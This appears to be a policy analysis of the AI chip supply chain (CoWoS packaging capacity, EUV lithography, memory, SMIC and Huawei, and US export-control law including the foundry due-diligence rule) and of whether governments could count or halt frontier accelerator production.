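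Demand should grow faster than capacity from 2026 to 2027. Morgan Stanley expects customers to want 1.38 million CoWoS wafers in 2026 and 2.68 million in 2027, according to Wallstreetcn. In this forecast, Nvidia's demand rises from 780,000 to 1.2 million, but its share falls from about 56% to 45%. AMD's demand quadruples to 530,000. Yang's *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (2026) attributes the shift to demand for processors that run AI agents.

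TSMC alone probably can't meet that demand. If its capacity rose steadily from 130,000 wafers a month to 200,000 during 2027, it could process about 2 million over the year, 700,000 fewer than Morgan Stanley expects customers to want. UBS, which also counts other companies' CoWoS lines, expects industry capacity to grow from 160,000 wafers a month to 250,000. At the same steady pace, that would be 2.46 million over the year, just under UBS's demand forecast of 2.48 million. So the other packaging companies may determine whether there is a shortage in 2027.

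The shortage continues for now. In July, TSMC's chief executive called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" when asked about competition from EMIB, according to Wang's *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (2026). Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) found little change in September. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cited an unconfirmed report that TSMC might raise prices by up to a fifth.

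### From wafers to accelerators

Morgan Stanley expects the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek to need 180,000 CoWoS wafers in 2027. A supplier told Wallstreetcn that MediaTek's demand comes mostly from a Google TPU and corresponds to about 3.6 million chips. That is about 20 packages per wafer.

Larger packages take up more of each wafer. By a simple geometric estimate, only about ten interposers the size of 5.5 reticles fit on a 300 mm wafer. The table shows what TSMC could make in a year at each reported capacity.

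| Wafers a month | Packages a year at 20 per wafer | Packages a year at 10 per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 130,000 (end of 2026) | 31 million | 16 million |
| 200,000 (2027) | 48 million | 24 million |
| 260,000 (2028) | 62 million | 31 million |

These figures are upper limits on accelerator production, because the same lines also package server processors and network chips. But a year's production at the end-of-2026 rate could roughly equal the stock of about 20 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. At that rate, a regulator who began tracking new chips a year late could miss a similar number.

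### Intel's packaging customers

Microsoft is the only large AI customer to have confirmed that it will use EMIB. Intel (2026) announced the agreement on 18 November as part of a deal that also includes its Xeon server processors. In *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (2026), Shilov calls Microsoft the first company to commit publicly to the technology. The 70% in the title is the yield for making wafers, not for packaging.

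The announcement covers chips that Microsoft designs for its Azure cloud, but the companies did not disclose the agreement's value or volume, according to the Chinese site JRJ's *微软与英特尔达成长期合作* (2026). Microsoft's first two Maia accelerators used TSMC's wafers and CoWoS-S. Microsoft released the Maia 300 in October, with a compute die made on TSMC's N2P process. If the agreement covers later Maia chips, Microsoft could keep buying wafers from TSMC and have Intel package them.

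Google's plans appear larger but are unconfirmed. It has reportedly chosen Intel's EMIB-T packaging for a TPU codenamed Humufish, due in the second half of 2027. In June, James's *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (2026) said that booking was for 2028. SemiWiki reads comments by Intel's finance chief as implying several million units, and estimates that Google's TPU shipments totaled two to three million in 2025. Intel could therefore package about as many TPUs in one year as Google received from all its suppliers in 2025.

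Wallstreetcn also lists Nvidia's future Feynman accelerator and a Meta server processor among the products that may use EMIB. The memory maker SK Hynix is testing its stacks with Intel's packaging, and customers can't switch to that packaging unless their memory works reliably in it.

TrendForce mentions several reasons for customers to leave CoWoS: the shortage, Nvidia's hold on most of the capacity, the limits on package size, and pressure to produce in the United States. The other reasons could keep customers with Intel even if the shortage ends. Kuo points out that Humufish output also depends on the supply of substrates. Intel could therefore deliver late even with enough EMIB-T capacity.

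### The packaging contractors

ASE and its subsidiary SPIL should have about 30,000 wafers a month of CoWoS-type capacity at the end of 2026 and 50,000 a year later, according to Wallstreetcn. Amkor, an American contractor with most of its plants in Asia, should grow from 20,000 to 30,000. Together they would then have 80,000, more than TSMC had at the end of 2025.

New packaging lines also take less time to set up than new fabs. Chen reports lead times of seven to nine months for packaging equipment, while a fab takes two to three years to build. The assumption that new producers appear slowly is therefore weaker for packaging than for wafer production, and a regulator would have less time to arrange inspections.

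By these estimates, companies other than TSMC will have between a quarter and a third of CoWoS-type capacity at the end of 2026. Akimitsu's figure for TSMC is higher than this implies, at about 90%, but it measures something different. A contractor can own a packaging line while TSMC still decides whose chips go through it.

| Packaging capacity | Who mainly decides whose chips it handles |
|---|---|
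| TSMC's own CoWoS plants | TSMC |
| An OSAT doing one step of CoWoS under contract to TSMC | TSMC |
| An OSAT running the whole CoWoS process for a customer such as AMD | The OSAT and its customer, although TSMC has to release the wafers |
| ASE's FOCoS and SPIL's FOEB, their own methods | The OSAT |
| Intel's EMIB | Intel |
| Samsung's I-Cube | Samsung |

TSMC directs the capacity in the first two rows, while the last three rely on methods that their owners developed themselves. The OSATs' CoWoS lines for AMD and others fall in between, because they give customers another supplier but may still depend on TSMC's specifications and cooperation. The forecasts do not divide the 80,000 wafers among these categories, so we should treat that number as an upper limit on the OSATs' independent capacity.

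Much of this capacity will also be used for products other than accelerators. AMD plans to rely mainly on outside contractors for its Venice server processors, which would use about 270,000 wafers in 2027. If the contractors' capacity rose steadily from 50,000 to 80,000 wafers a month during the year, Venice would take about a third of it.

### When wafers and packaging come from different companies

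A customer can move just one stage of production away from TSMC. It could buy wafers from Samsung or Intel and have TSMC package them, or buy wafers from TSMC and have another company do the packaging. These choices have opposite effects on a regulator who watches only packaging plants.

If Samsung made a processor for OpenAI and TSMC packaged it, inspectors in TSMC's packaging plants could count every finished accelerator without visiting Samsung's fab. This arrangement would do little for supply security, though, because a blockade of Taiwan would still stop the packaging. None of the reported orders at Samsung or Intel is known to work this way, and TSMC has little reason to give scarce packaging capacity to a competitor's wafers.

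Customers are already planning to have dies made by TSMC packaged elsewhere. According to Kuo, MediaTek would order the main compute die of Google's Humufish from TSMC, and Intel would package the chip. Inspectors who visited only TSMC's packaging plants would never see the finished chips. They would also have to work at Intel's packaging plants, or count the wafers as they left TSMC's fabs.

TSMC makes advanced wafers in Arizona but can't yet package them there, so it has to send them to Taiwan for CoWoS. Inspectors in Taiwan can still count the finished accelerators, but the American government has direct authority only over the wafer production. If Taiwan were blockaded, the Arizona fabs could keep making processors but would have nowhere nearby to package them with CoWoS. Wccftech describes the lack of packaging plants in the United States as one of the biggest bottlenecks in the country's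 chip supply.

The gap should narrow around the end of the decade, once TSMC's Arizona packaging plant is running. In October 2024, TSMC and Amkor announced that TSMC would also buy packaging services from a plant Amkor was planning in Arizona. Both plants would bring packaging under US jurisdiction, but TSMC would run one and be an important customer of the other.

Intel offers a more independent route. It has a packaging plant in New Mexico, and its EMIB technology can join dies from different foundries. A customer could in principle have TSMC make wafers in Arizona and Intel package the chips in New Mexico. But the customer would first have to design the package for EMIB, so chips designed for CoWoS could not be switched over quickly in a crisis.

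Packaging plants are also becoming less specialized in accelerators than Epoch AI's figures for 2025 suggest. In 2027, Nvidia's Vera and AMD's Venice, both server processors, would use at least 370,000 CoWoS-type wafers, or about 14% of the demand that Morgan Stanley forecasts. Broadcom's network chips would use more. UBS expects cloud AI products to grow from 35% of demand for TSMC's 3nm wafers in 2025 to 72% in 2027. Most wafers at a 3nm fab would then be for AI too, which would make counting them more practical than in 2025.

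### Whether CoWoS has an alternative

Koopmanschap and Barten wrote in July 2026 that CoWoS had "no current alternative at comparable scale or yield". They gave this as one reason governments could monitor chip production and, if necessary, halt it.

The claim was right about yield. The only published yield for EMIB-T, the version meant for large accelerators, was about 90% before mass production, compared with 98% or more for TSMC. The claim was also right about scale if an alternative must be independent of TSMC and able to package leading accelerators. Intel was still preparing EMIB-T for volume production. The OSATs had substantial capacity, but much of it was planned for server processors, and an unknown share depended on TSMC.

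A reasonable test of "comparable" is a quarter of TSMC's volume. A quarter of 130,000 wafers a month would be 4 to 8 million packages a year, depending on their size. That would rise to 8 to 16 million by 2028 if TSMC reaches 260,000 wafers a month. Yields in mass production would also have to be about 95% or better, the bottom of the range Epoch AI gives for mature CoWoS-S.

Google's reported 3 million TPUs would fall well short of this test if counted by number, but might not if measured by package size. If each package were 9.5 reticles in size, only about five would fit on a CoWoS wafer. TSMC would need about 50,000 wafers a month to package 3 million of them, close to a fifth of its reported 2028 capacity. Orders from Microsoft and others could push Intel past a quarter of that capacity. An OSAT could refute the claim sooner by packaging a leading accelerator in volume with its own method.

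Even a packager with 2% of TSMC's end-of-2026 capacity could complete 300,000 to 600,000 accelerators a year, far too many to go unmonitored under a treaty that covers clusters of more than 16 H100s. Governments that wanted to halt all production would need to act before any alternative reached that size. But Koopmanschap and Barten's broader argument requires only that governments can monitor every packager. TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Intel and Samsung are still few enough to monitor, provided that inspectors visit all five.

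## The machines and memory every foundry needs, and China's attempt to replace them

TSMC, Samsung and Intel all print their most advanced chips on ASML's EUV machines, and nearly all their AI customers buy high-bandwidth memory from the same three companies. Moving an order from one foundry to another doesn't change that. SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes AI processors without EUV machines, so it is the best test of whether a foundry can do without these suppliers. So far it has only partly succeeded. The processors it makes for Huawei, its main AI customer, are weaker than those TSMC makes for Nvidia, and Huawei can't get enough memory to go with them.

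### Why nobody has copied EUV

A lithography machine projects a shrunken image of a circuit pattern onto the wafer. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* gives the formula for the smallest feature it can print:

smallest feature = *k*₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how well the optics gather and focus light. Engineers can lower *k*₁ by refining the optics and the process, but not below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are called immersion machines because a film of water between the lens and the wafer raises their aperture, to 1.35. They use 193 nm light, so with *k*₁ at 0.3 they can print features of about 43 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so a standard EUV machine with an aperture of 0.33 can print features of about 12 nm at the same *k*₁.

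EUV light's short wavelength makes it hard to work with. The machine makes the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the beam must travel through a vacuum and be directed by mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects about 70% of the light, which leaves less than 3% after ten reflections. The source must therefore be very powerful and the mirrors nearly perfect.

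Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany is ASML's only supplier of optics, including the mirrors, under an exclusive arrangement. ASML says that without Zeiss it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". Many other parts also have a single supplier, so a country that wanted to copy ASML's EUV machine would have to copy much of its supply chain too. Even ASML took five years to go from introducing its current EUV platform in 2013 to its first system for high-volume production.

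China has some leverage in return because ASML's machines contain magnets that depend on rare earths. In 2025, China restricted exports of some of these elements, then suspended the restrictions until November 2026 under a trade agreement with the United States. ASML reported no material effect on its customers.

### Where the machines go

ASML recorded sales of 48 EUV machines in 2025, up from 44 in 2024, according to its chief financial officer, Dassen, in *Financial performance*. Its annual report doesn't name its main customers, but the largest accounted for 23.9% of sales and the top two for 38.0%. The largest was probably TSMC, because Taiwanese customers accounted for 25.5% of sales, while the South Korean share of 25.0% includes both Samsung and SK Hynix. China accounted for 29.1%, more than either Taiwan or South Korea, although it can't buy EUV machines.

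Foundries also compete with memory makers for these machines. According to heise online's *Lithography systems*, memory makers accounted for most of ASML's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and South Korea was the company's largest market.

In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity for 2026 at around 65 standard EUV machines. It planned 30% more for 2027 and was considering a further 30% for 2028, which would raise capacity to about 85 and then 110. By October it expected the planned supply for both years to fall short of demand, and some customers were already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Most machines that Samsung or Intel buy in 2027 and 2028 will therefore leave fewer for TSMC and memory makers.

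This shortage limits the industry's total growth more than it limits any one newcomer. ASML rates its current standard model at 220 wafers an hour, or almost 160,000 exposures a month if the machine never stopped. If a process needs 20 EUV exposures per wafer, one machine could support at most 8,000 finished wafers a month. Intel's possible 14A fab, with 20,000 wafers a month, would need at least three machines and perhaps twice as many, since machines stop for maintenance and slow down for difficult layers. Even six would be a small part of ASML's output in 2027. So Intel could probably equip one such fab during the shortage, but TSMC, Samsung and Intel couldn't all expand as fast as their customers would like.

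ASML also sells upgrades that make installed machines faster, so the limit isn't completely rigid. A government that wanted to cap chip production by capping machine sales would have to restrict upgrades too.

Foundries rely on ASML for maintenance, parts and software long after their machines are delivered. Service and upgrades brought ASML €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales. This reliance gives governments some influence over fabs that already have all their machines. American rules already use that influence by limiting the support that US persons can give to advanced Chinese fabs, even for equipment from other countries. It is unclear how quickly a loss of support would affect a fab. ASML doesn't say how long an EUV machine would keep running without support, and about 95% of the lithography systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use.

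### Memory, and Samsung's two businesses

SK Hynix leads the market for high-bandwidth memory, ahead of Samsung and Micron. Market shares of 57%, 22% and 21% would give exactly Akimitsu's concentration score of 4,174, but so would shares of 54%, 33% and 13%, so the gap between Samsung and Micron can't be calculated from the score alone. If the three companies make up the whole market, SK Hynix's share is between 45% and 57%.

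Samsung may be able to offer customers scarce memory and foundry capacity together, which would be a strong selling point. The two businesses already overlap. According to Counterpoint Research, the newest memory stacks account for part of the demand for Samsung's 4nm-class process.

More Western orders could make Samsung a safer supplier from a regulator's point of view. Samsung supplied most of the memory that China stockpiled before the American restrictions of December 2024. A summary of the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) suggests that Samsung made these sales because it had been shut out of Western AI supply chains. If OpenAI and Nvidia became large customers, Samsung would have more to lose by selling to China.

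Other inputs stay the same when an order moves to a different foundry. Designers use software from the same few companies whichever foundry they choose, and Japanese firms supply most of the advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Software is a less reliable means of control than photoresist, because an existing copy can keep working without the supplier's consent.

### How SMIC prints advanced chips without EUV

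SMIC patterns the same layer several times to make features smaller than immersion lithography can print in one exposure. In the simplest version, the fab prints every second line, etches those lines into the wafer, and then prints the remaining lines in the gaps. Further rounds allow finer patterns.

If a layer needs four exposures instead of one, a foundry needs four machines to do the work of one, along with extra etching and coating equipment. Each round of patterning also has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres. If a chip needed 30 extra rounds and each spoiled 1% of the chips, the extra patterning alone would spoil 26%. ASML sells EUV partly on the promise that a single exposure means fewer steps and better yield.

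SMIC's best process in mass production also fits only 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, while TSMC's N3P process fits about 224 million. The same circuit therefore needs about twice the area at SMIC, which lowers the yield. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at 5nm-class density or worse until at least the end of the decade.

Huawei has moved to smaller processor dies, which are less likely to contain a defect. Its 910C accelerator had two dies of about 665 mm² each, while the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm². SMIC doesn't publish its yields, but under a simple model of random defects, if 70% of 100 mm² dies worked, 9% of the 910C's dies and 24% of the 950's would work.

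Even this older technology depends on imports. SMIC's advanced lines use foreign immersion machines, and ASML needs an export licence to sell certain models. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China began producing its own immersion machines in 2026, for limited commercial use. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts output at only about five a year, compared with ASML's 130. Controls on immersion machines also need Japan's cooperation, because Nikon and Canon compete with ASML in DUV.

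### Why wafers are not Huawei's main problem

The SemiAnalysis report conservatively estimates SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. These figures come from a model because SMIC doesn't disclose its advanced capacity. TSMC's target for its 3nm process alone is 165,000 wafers a month.

SMIC would need only a small part of this capacity for Huawei's accelerators. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which need 2.14 million dies. A wafer holds about 143 of these dies. If 30% of them worked, SMIC would need about 50,000 wafers for the year, less than one month's production at the 2026 rate. If only 10% worked, it would need two and a half months' production. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) therefore identify memory as the bottleneck in their SemiAnalysis report.

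McGuire is more doubtful about SMIC in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. The Ascend 950 has weaker specifications than the 910C, and McGuire thinks this may mean that SMIC is struggling. TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, so SMIC may have made few or none of the 910Cs. Epoch AI offers a less drastic explanation, that Huawei chose smaller dies to improve yield. Either way, SMIC's process is immature, but sales of a million Ascend 950s would show that it can make AI processors in large numbers.

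Huawei may also get chips from its own fabs, which the SemiAnalysis report says it is building. However, 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* casts doubt on whether Huawei's own fab can make data-centre processors yet.

### China's share of new computing power

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Some of the disagreement is about how many finished chips it could assemble from stockpiled processors and memory.

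| Estimate | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 | Computing power in 2026, compared with Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, for all of China | 200,000 | No figure | No figure |
| SemiAnalysis | 200,000–300,000 | No figure | No figure |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | About 2% |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4% |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Under 4%, at most 6% |

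JP Morgan's forecast is lower than Epoch AI's. According to 3DTested, the bank expected Huawei to get 800,000 to 850,000 large dies from Chinese fabs in 2026. Based on die area, that would be enough for about 700,000 to 740,000 Ascend 950s.

Chinese companies supply a smaller share of the world's new AI computing power than a comparison with Nvidia alone would suggest, because Google, Amazon and AMD also supply accelerators. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's 2026 output to equal 23 million H100s, about 26 times Huawei's. If Nvidia supplied two-thirds of the world's total, Huawei would supply about 2.5%. Cambricon and other Chinese designers would raise China's share to perhaps 3%. Allowing for the range in the table, a reasonable estimate is between 1% and 5%. This estimate excludes chips made in earlier years and foreign chips that Chinese companies import, smuggle or rent.

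Chinese memory makers won't soon change this. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Epoch AI thinks its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The Chinese suppliers, chiefly CXMT, are expanding fast, and Nvidia's lead in usable memory should shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But Nvidia is getting more computing power from each gigabyte, and that advantage should grow from almost 3 times to 9 times over the same period. Together, the two gaps would put Nvidia's output at about 100 times Huawei's in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made that year, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

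### Progress on a Chinese EUV machine

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented a prototype EUV light source and said that 90% of its components were Chinese. The light source produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). ASML's sources had reached about 250 watts when EUV entered volume production. A lithography machine also needs mirrors, moving stages and control software of similar quality. China has a prototype of a whole EUV machine, but James reports that it has made no chips.

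Epoch AI thinks Chinese EUV machines are unlikely to arrive until after 2030. Experts interviewed for Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubt that China can build a viable machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, suspects that China's announcements of progress are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Another professor mentions the pressure on state-funded projects to show results. Ahn says that China announced a DUV machine several years ago and that he has yet to hear of it in mass production. However, China has since begun to produce immersion machines, so an early announcement may eventually lead to a real product.

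"Viable" may be too strict a standard for AI governance. A commercial chipmaker needs a machine that competes with ASML's on cost, but a government might pay for a slow and unreliable one. On the assumptions above, Huawei needs only about 4,000 wafers a month to make a million accelerators a year. A Chinese EUV machine running at a tenth of ASML's rated speed could support up to 800 wafers a month. Five such machines might be enough, or perhaps ten if they broke down often. China could make a significant number of AI chips with EUV before it had a machine that any foreign foundry would buy.

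### A wafer at Samsung and a wafer at SMIC

With more inspection, governments could recover most of the control they would lose if chip production moved to Samsung, but doing the same at SMIC would depend on China's consent.

| What a government might want | Wafer moved from TSMC to Samsung | Wafer made at SMIC |
|---|---|---|
| To count the chips | Access to a second company's records | China's consent |
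| To add an oversight function | South Korea's cooperation and some redesign | China's consent |
| To limit new production lines | Control of ASML's EUV sales | Control of immersion machines and parts, until China can replace them |
| To stop accelerator production | Control of memory, or an order to the foundry | Control of memory, weakened by stockpiles, smuggling and Chinese supply |

Making 50,000 wafers a year at SMIC would therefore weaken a government's ability to halt all frontier AI development more than making 240,000 at a new Intel fab would, provided the United States was willing to join the halt. If China joined an agreement and admitted inspectors, SMIC's wafers would be as easy to count as any other foundry's, at least until China withdrew.

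Production at an allied foundry isn't automatically under control either. TSMC made nearly three million dies for Huawei, enough for almost 1.5 million accelerators with two dies each. TSMC already dominated the market at the time, so concentrating production there did not prevent this.

### Whether export controls slow China down

American controls bar Chinese companies from having advanced AI chips made abroad, which pushes their orders towards SMIC. The controls reduce the number of chips China gets, but they also move its remaining production to a foundry that other governments can't inspect. People disagree about whether the controls delay or speed up China's self-sufficiency.

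McGuire thinks they are working. He compares Nvidia's and Huawei's product plans, which show Nvidia's best chip going from five times as powerful as Huawei's in 2025 to 17 times in late 2027. Even in his high case for Huawei, its total computing power falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. In December 2025, the Trump administration decided to let China buy Nvidia's H200 chips. McGuire calculates that three million of them would provide more computing power than China could make in any year before 2028 or 2029.

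There is also evidence that the controls have helped Chinese chipmakers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) links the controls to faster Chinese chip production and says Chinese developers have started to run, and sometimes train, strong models on domestic chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. It also reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero. Large, dependable orders give Chinese suppliers money and a reason to improve. According to Axios, DeepSeek is reportedly working on its own chips as well. Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) reports that SMIC's revenue jumped 20% in the second quarter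 of 2026, but this is weaker evidence because the increase came mostly from parts other than AI processors.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. If self-sufficiency means the share of the chips China uses that are made in China, cutting off imports raises it, however few chips China makes. If it means the ability to match foreign production, Huawei is still falling behind. A ban on selling finished chips to China also gives Huawei more customers, while a ban on EUV machines and memory limits what it can sell them. The chip ban may well have sped up Chinese investment even as the ban on machines and memory held down output.

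It is hard to isolate the effect of US export controls on China's chip industry. China was subsidising the industry long before the United States restricted AI chips in October 2022. Beijing has also blocked some imports itself, including Nvidia's H20, a move McGuire considers a negotiating tactic. Huawei would have gained customers from that decision even if Washington had allowed every sale.

On present evidence, controls on machines and memory have slowed Chinese production. It is plausible but unproven that controls as a whole have sped it up. Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026, so Huawei's output in 2027 will be a useful test. If Huawei still makes more than 1.5 million comparable accelerators without large-scale smuggling, Chinese memory will have improved faster than Epoch AI expects. A fall in output would mean that the stockpile had masked the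 effect of the memory controls.

An early sign that China can replace ASML's lithography machines would be SMIC adding advanced capacity mainly with Chinese immersion machines. Volume production on a Chinese EUV machine would show that China can replace ASML, but not whether export controls sped this up. The evidence would have to go beyond a prototype or a few test chips and include a product on sale in large numbers, independent analysis showing that SMIC printed it with EUV, and output of at least a few thousand wafers a month.

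## Which governments can give orders to which foundries

All the foundries that Western AI developers are considering have their fabs in the United States or in countries that cooperate with it on chip controls, and all of them use American machines. The US government can therefore restrict where TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Japan's Rapidus send advanced chips, whichever of them wins an order. It has much less power to inspect a fab abroad or halt its production, and needs the host country's government to do either.

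### Authority by site

| Fabs | Host country's main export law | Who else has a legal hold |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC in Taiwan | Foreign Trade Act | United States, through American tools |
| TSMC in Arizona | US Export Control Reform Act | Taiwan, which must approve its chipmakers' large investments abroad |
| Samsung in South Korea | Foreign Trade Act | United States, through American tools |
| Samsung in Texas | US Export Control Reform Act | South Korea, which reviews transfers of key technology abroad |
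| Intel in the United States | US Export Control Reform Act | No comparable foreign authority |
| Intel in Ireland | EU dual-use regulation and Irish export law | United States, through American tools and the parent company |
| Rapidus in Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | United States, through American tools |

These trade laws let a government license shipments, demand records and punish companies that lie, but they don't let it cap the number of chips a fab makes for domestic customers. Most of these governments would probably need new legislation to post inspectors who count wafers or to halt production under a treaty. The US Defense Production Act lets the president put chosen orders ahead of others, which is useful in a shortage but falls far short of a power to shut down a production line.

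Because TSMC's Arizona fabs are in the United States, the chips made there are American products, and American export rules apply to them wherever they go. When TSMC sends Arizona wafers to Taiwan for packaging, it is exporting from the United States. American courts can order the Arizona subsidiary to hand over documents, and federal agents can search its premises with a warrant. Taiwan's government still has some control over which technology TSMC may take to Arizona.

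Moving production to the United States can take chip sales outside export rules, which cover a transfer between two companies in Taiwan but not a sale between two companies in the United States. If Intel made a processor in Arizona, packaged it in New Mexico and sold it to a data centre in Texas, no one would need an export licence. The US government would have more power over that fab than over any in Taiwan, but the export system would give it no record of the chip. A government that wanted to count all chips would need a separate domestic rule.

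### How American rules reach a fab abroad

The foreign direct product rule applies American export controls to goods made outside the United States with American technology. It can cover an AI processor made at a Samsung fab in South Korea.

1. The fab contains machines that someone designed or built using certain American technology or software. Such a machine is a "direct product" of that technology, even if a company assembled it outside the United States.
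2. If the machine is essential to production, it counts as a "major component" of the plant, and this brings the plant's output within the rule's reach. A chip can also qualify because its designers used certain American software.
3. The processor exceeds the performance limits that define a restricted AI chip.
4. Its destination falls within the rule. For advanced chips, that now means anywhere in the world.
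5. Samsung must then follow American export rules for that chip, and obtain an American licence if the destination, buyer or intended use requires one.

The first three steps don't depend on the nationality of Samsung or its customer. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, considers American technology, software and tools necessary for making any advanced chip. As long as that is true, a customer can't avoid the rule by choosing a different foundry.

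BIS has applied the rule to foreign factories. In June 2026 it fined Bosch about $36 million over sensors and software that two German subsidiaries had made for Huawei, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The plants' chipmaking machines and microcontrollers were direct products of American technology. BIS concluded that Bosch's small American compliance team lacked the expertise to handle the rule when it appeared in 2020.

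The US government also uses export licences to influence how foundries divide their capacity. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), companies that want to sell certain AI chips to China must certify that making them won't take foundry capacity from American customers. TSMC makes most of those chips in Taiwan, so an American agency is in effect setting conditions on how Taiwanese factories are used.

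The rule covers more than the United States can enforce. In May 2025, BIS warned that anyone who used Huawei's Ascend chips might be breaking American law. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* explains that buyers were supposed to check whether the designer had been allowed to send its technology to the fab, and whether the fab had been allowed to send the chips back. The warning may deter buyers outside China, but it doesn't stop SMIC from making the chips. The rule works on TSMC and Samsung because they need American suppliers and customers, and because their governments permit enforcement. American officials need the host government's consent to visit a fab in Taiwan or South Korea.

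### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

The largest known failure of these controls happened at TSMC, when it had almost no competition. Huawei had been under strict US restrictions since 2020. In 2023 and 2024 a Chinese chip designer, Sophgo, ordered dies from TSMC as if they were for its own products. In October 2024 researchers at TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC-made die inside. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, but the US government put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025.

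John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, put TSMC's sales to Sophgo at about $500 million in a 2026 letter. That money bought the nearly three million dies that Huawei received, but it was only roughly 0.3% of TSMC's revenue over the two years of sales. If a 7nm wafer cost about $9,000, a common estimate, Sophgo needed only around 2,300 wafers a month. A customer can therefore be too small to attract much attention at a large foundry and still matter a great deal for AI.

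TSMC's screening depended heavily on what customers said about their chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why this screening was weak. A contract could forbid the foundry from analysing the customer's design files, and even with the files it was hard to judge how the finished chip would perform. If another company did the packaging, the foundry might never see the final product.

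Moolenaar's letter says TSMC faces a possible $1 billion penalty, which is twice the value of the sales. Miller & Chevalier describe the same maximum, twice the transaction value, in the case of Applied Materials, which paid about $252 million over chipmaking equipment it had shipped through South Korea. TSMC takes in $1 billion of revenue in between two and three days. The penalty was still only a possibility in August 2026, 22 months after the discovery.

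### The due-diligence rule

BIS responded in January 2025 with what the industry calls the foundry due-diligence rule. When a foundry or packaging company wants to ship a logic chip made on a 16/14nm or newer process, it must presume that the chip is a restricted AI chip intended for data centres. Unless it can overcome that presumption, it must follow all the rules for such chips, including any licence requirement. The original text applied that requirement to shipments to or within any country outside the United States, so it covered even TSMC's transfers of dies to a packager in Taiwan.

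There were three ways to overcome the presumption.

1. The designer was one that BIS trusted. "Approved" designers had passed an American government review, and the first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom and MediaTek. "Authorised" designers hadn't been through this review, but had their headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, had no Chinese parent company, and agreed to have the foundry report on them.
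2. The foundry packaged the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attested that the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. An approved packager did the work and attested to the same thing. The first list had 24 companies, including ASE, Amkor, TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

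The company calculates the transistor count by multiplying each die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit per square millimetre, then adding up the dies in the package. TSMC's N3P process fits about 224 million per square millimetre, so 30 billion transistors, the limit, take up about 134 mm². OpenAI's Jalapeño has a main die of about 858 mm² on that process, or roughly 190 billion transistors. Huawei's 665 mm² dies from TSMC would have had about 60 billion at a typical 7nm density, twice the limit, and Sophgo couldn't have qualified as a trusted designer.

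The new test fixed two weaknesses in the old one. Since 2023, BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. But some chips with fewer transistors exceeded the performance limits, and a customer could order dies just under the threshold and have someone else combine them in one package. The new test counts transistors across the whole package and also applies to chips without high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia's Groq LP30 probably exceeds the new transistor limit, since its 500 megabytes of on-chip memory alone would need about 24 billion transistors at the usual six per bit.

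For authorised designers, the foundry must also send BIS a quarterly report with the designer's identity, a customer-vetting form, the products and the quantity sold. The form covers warning signs such as a freight company named as the final destination or a customer who seems to be paying too much. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the rule's two main purposes as overseeing designers and packagers directly and getting chips into the right legal category.

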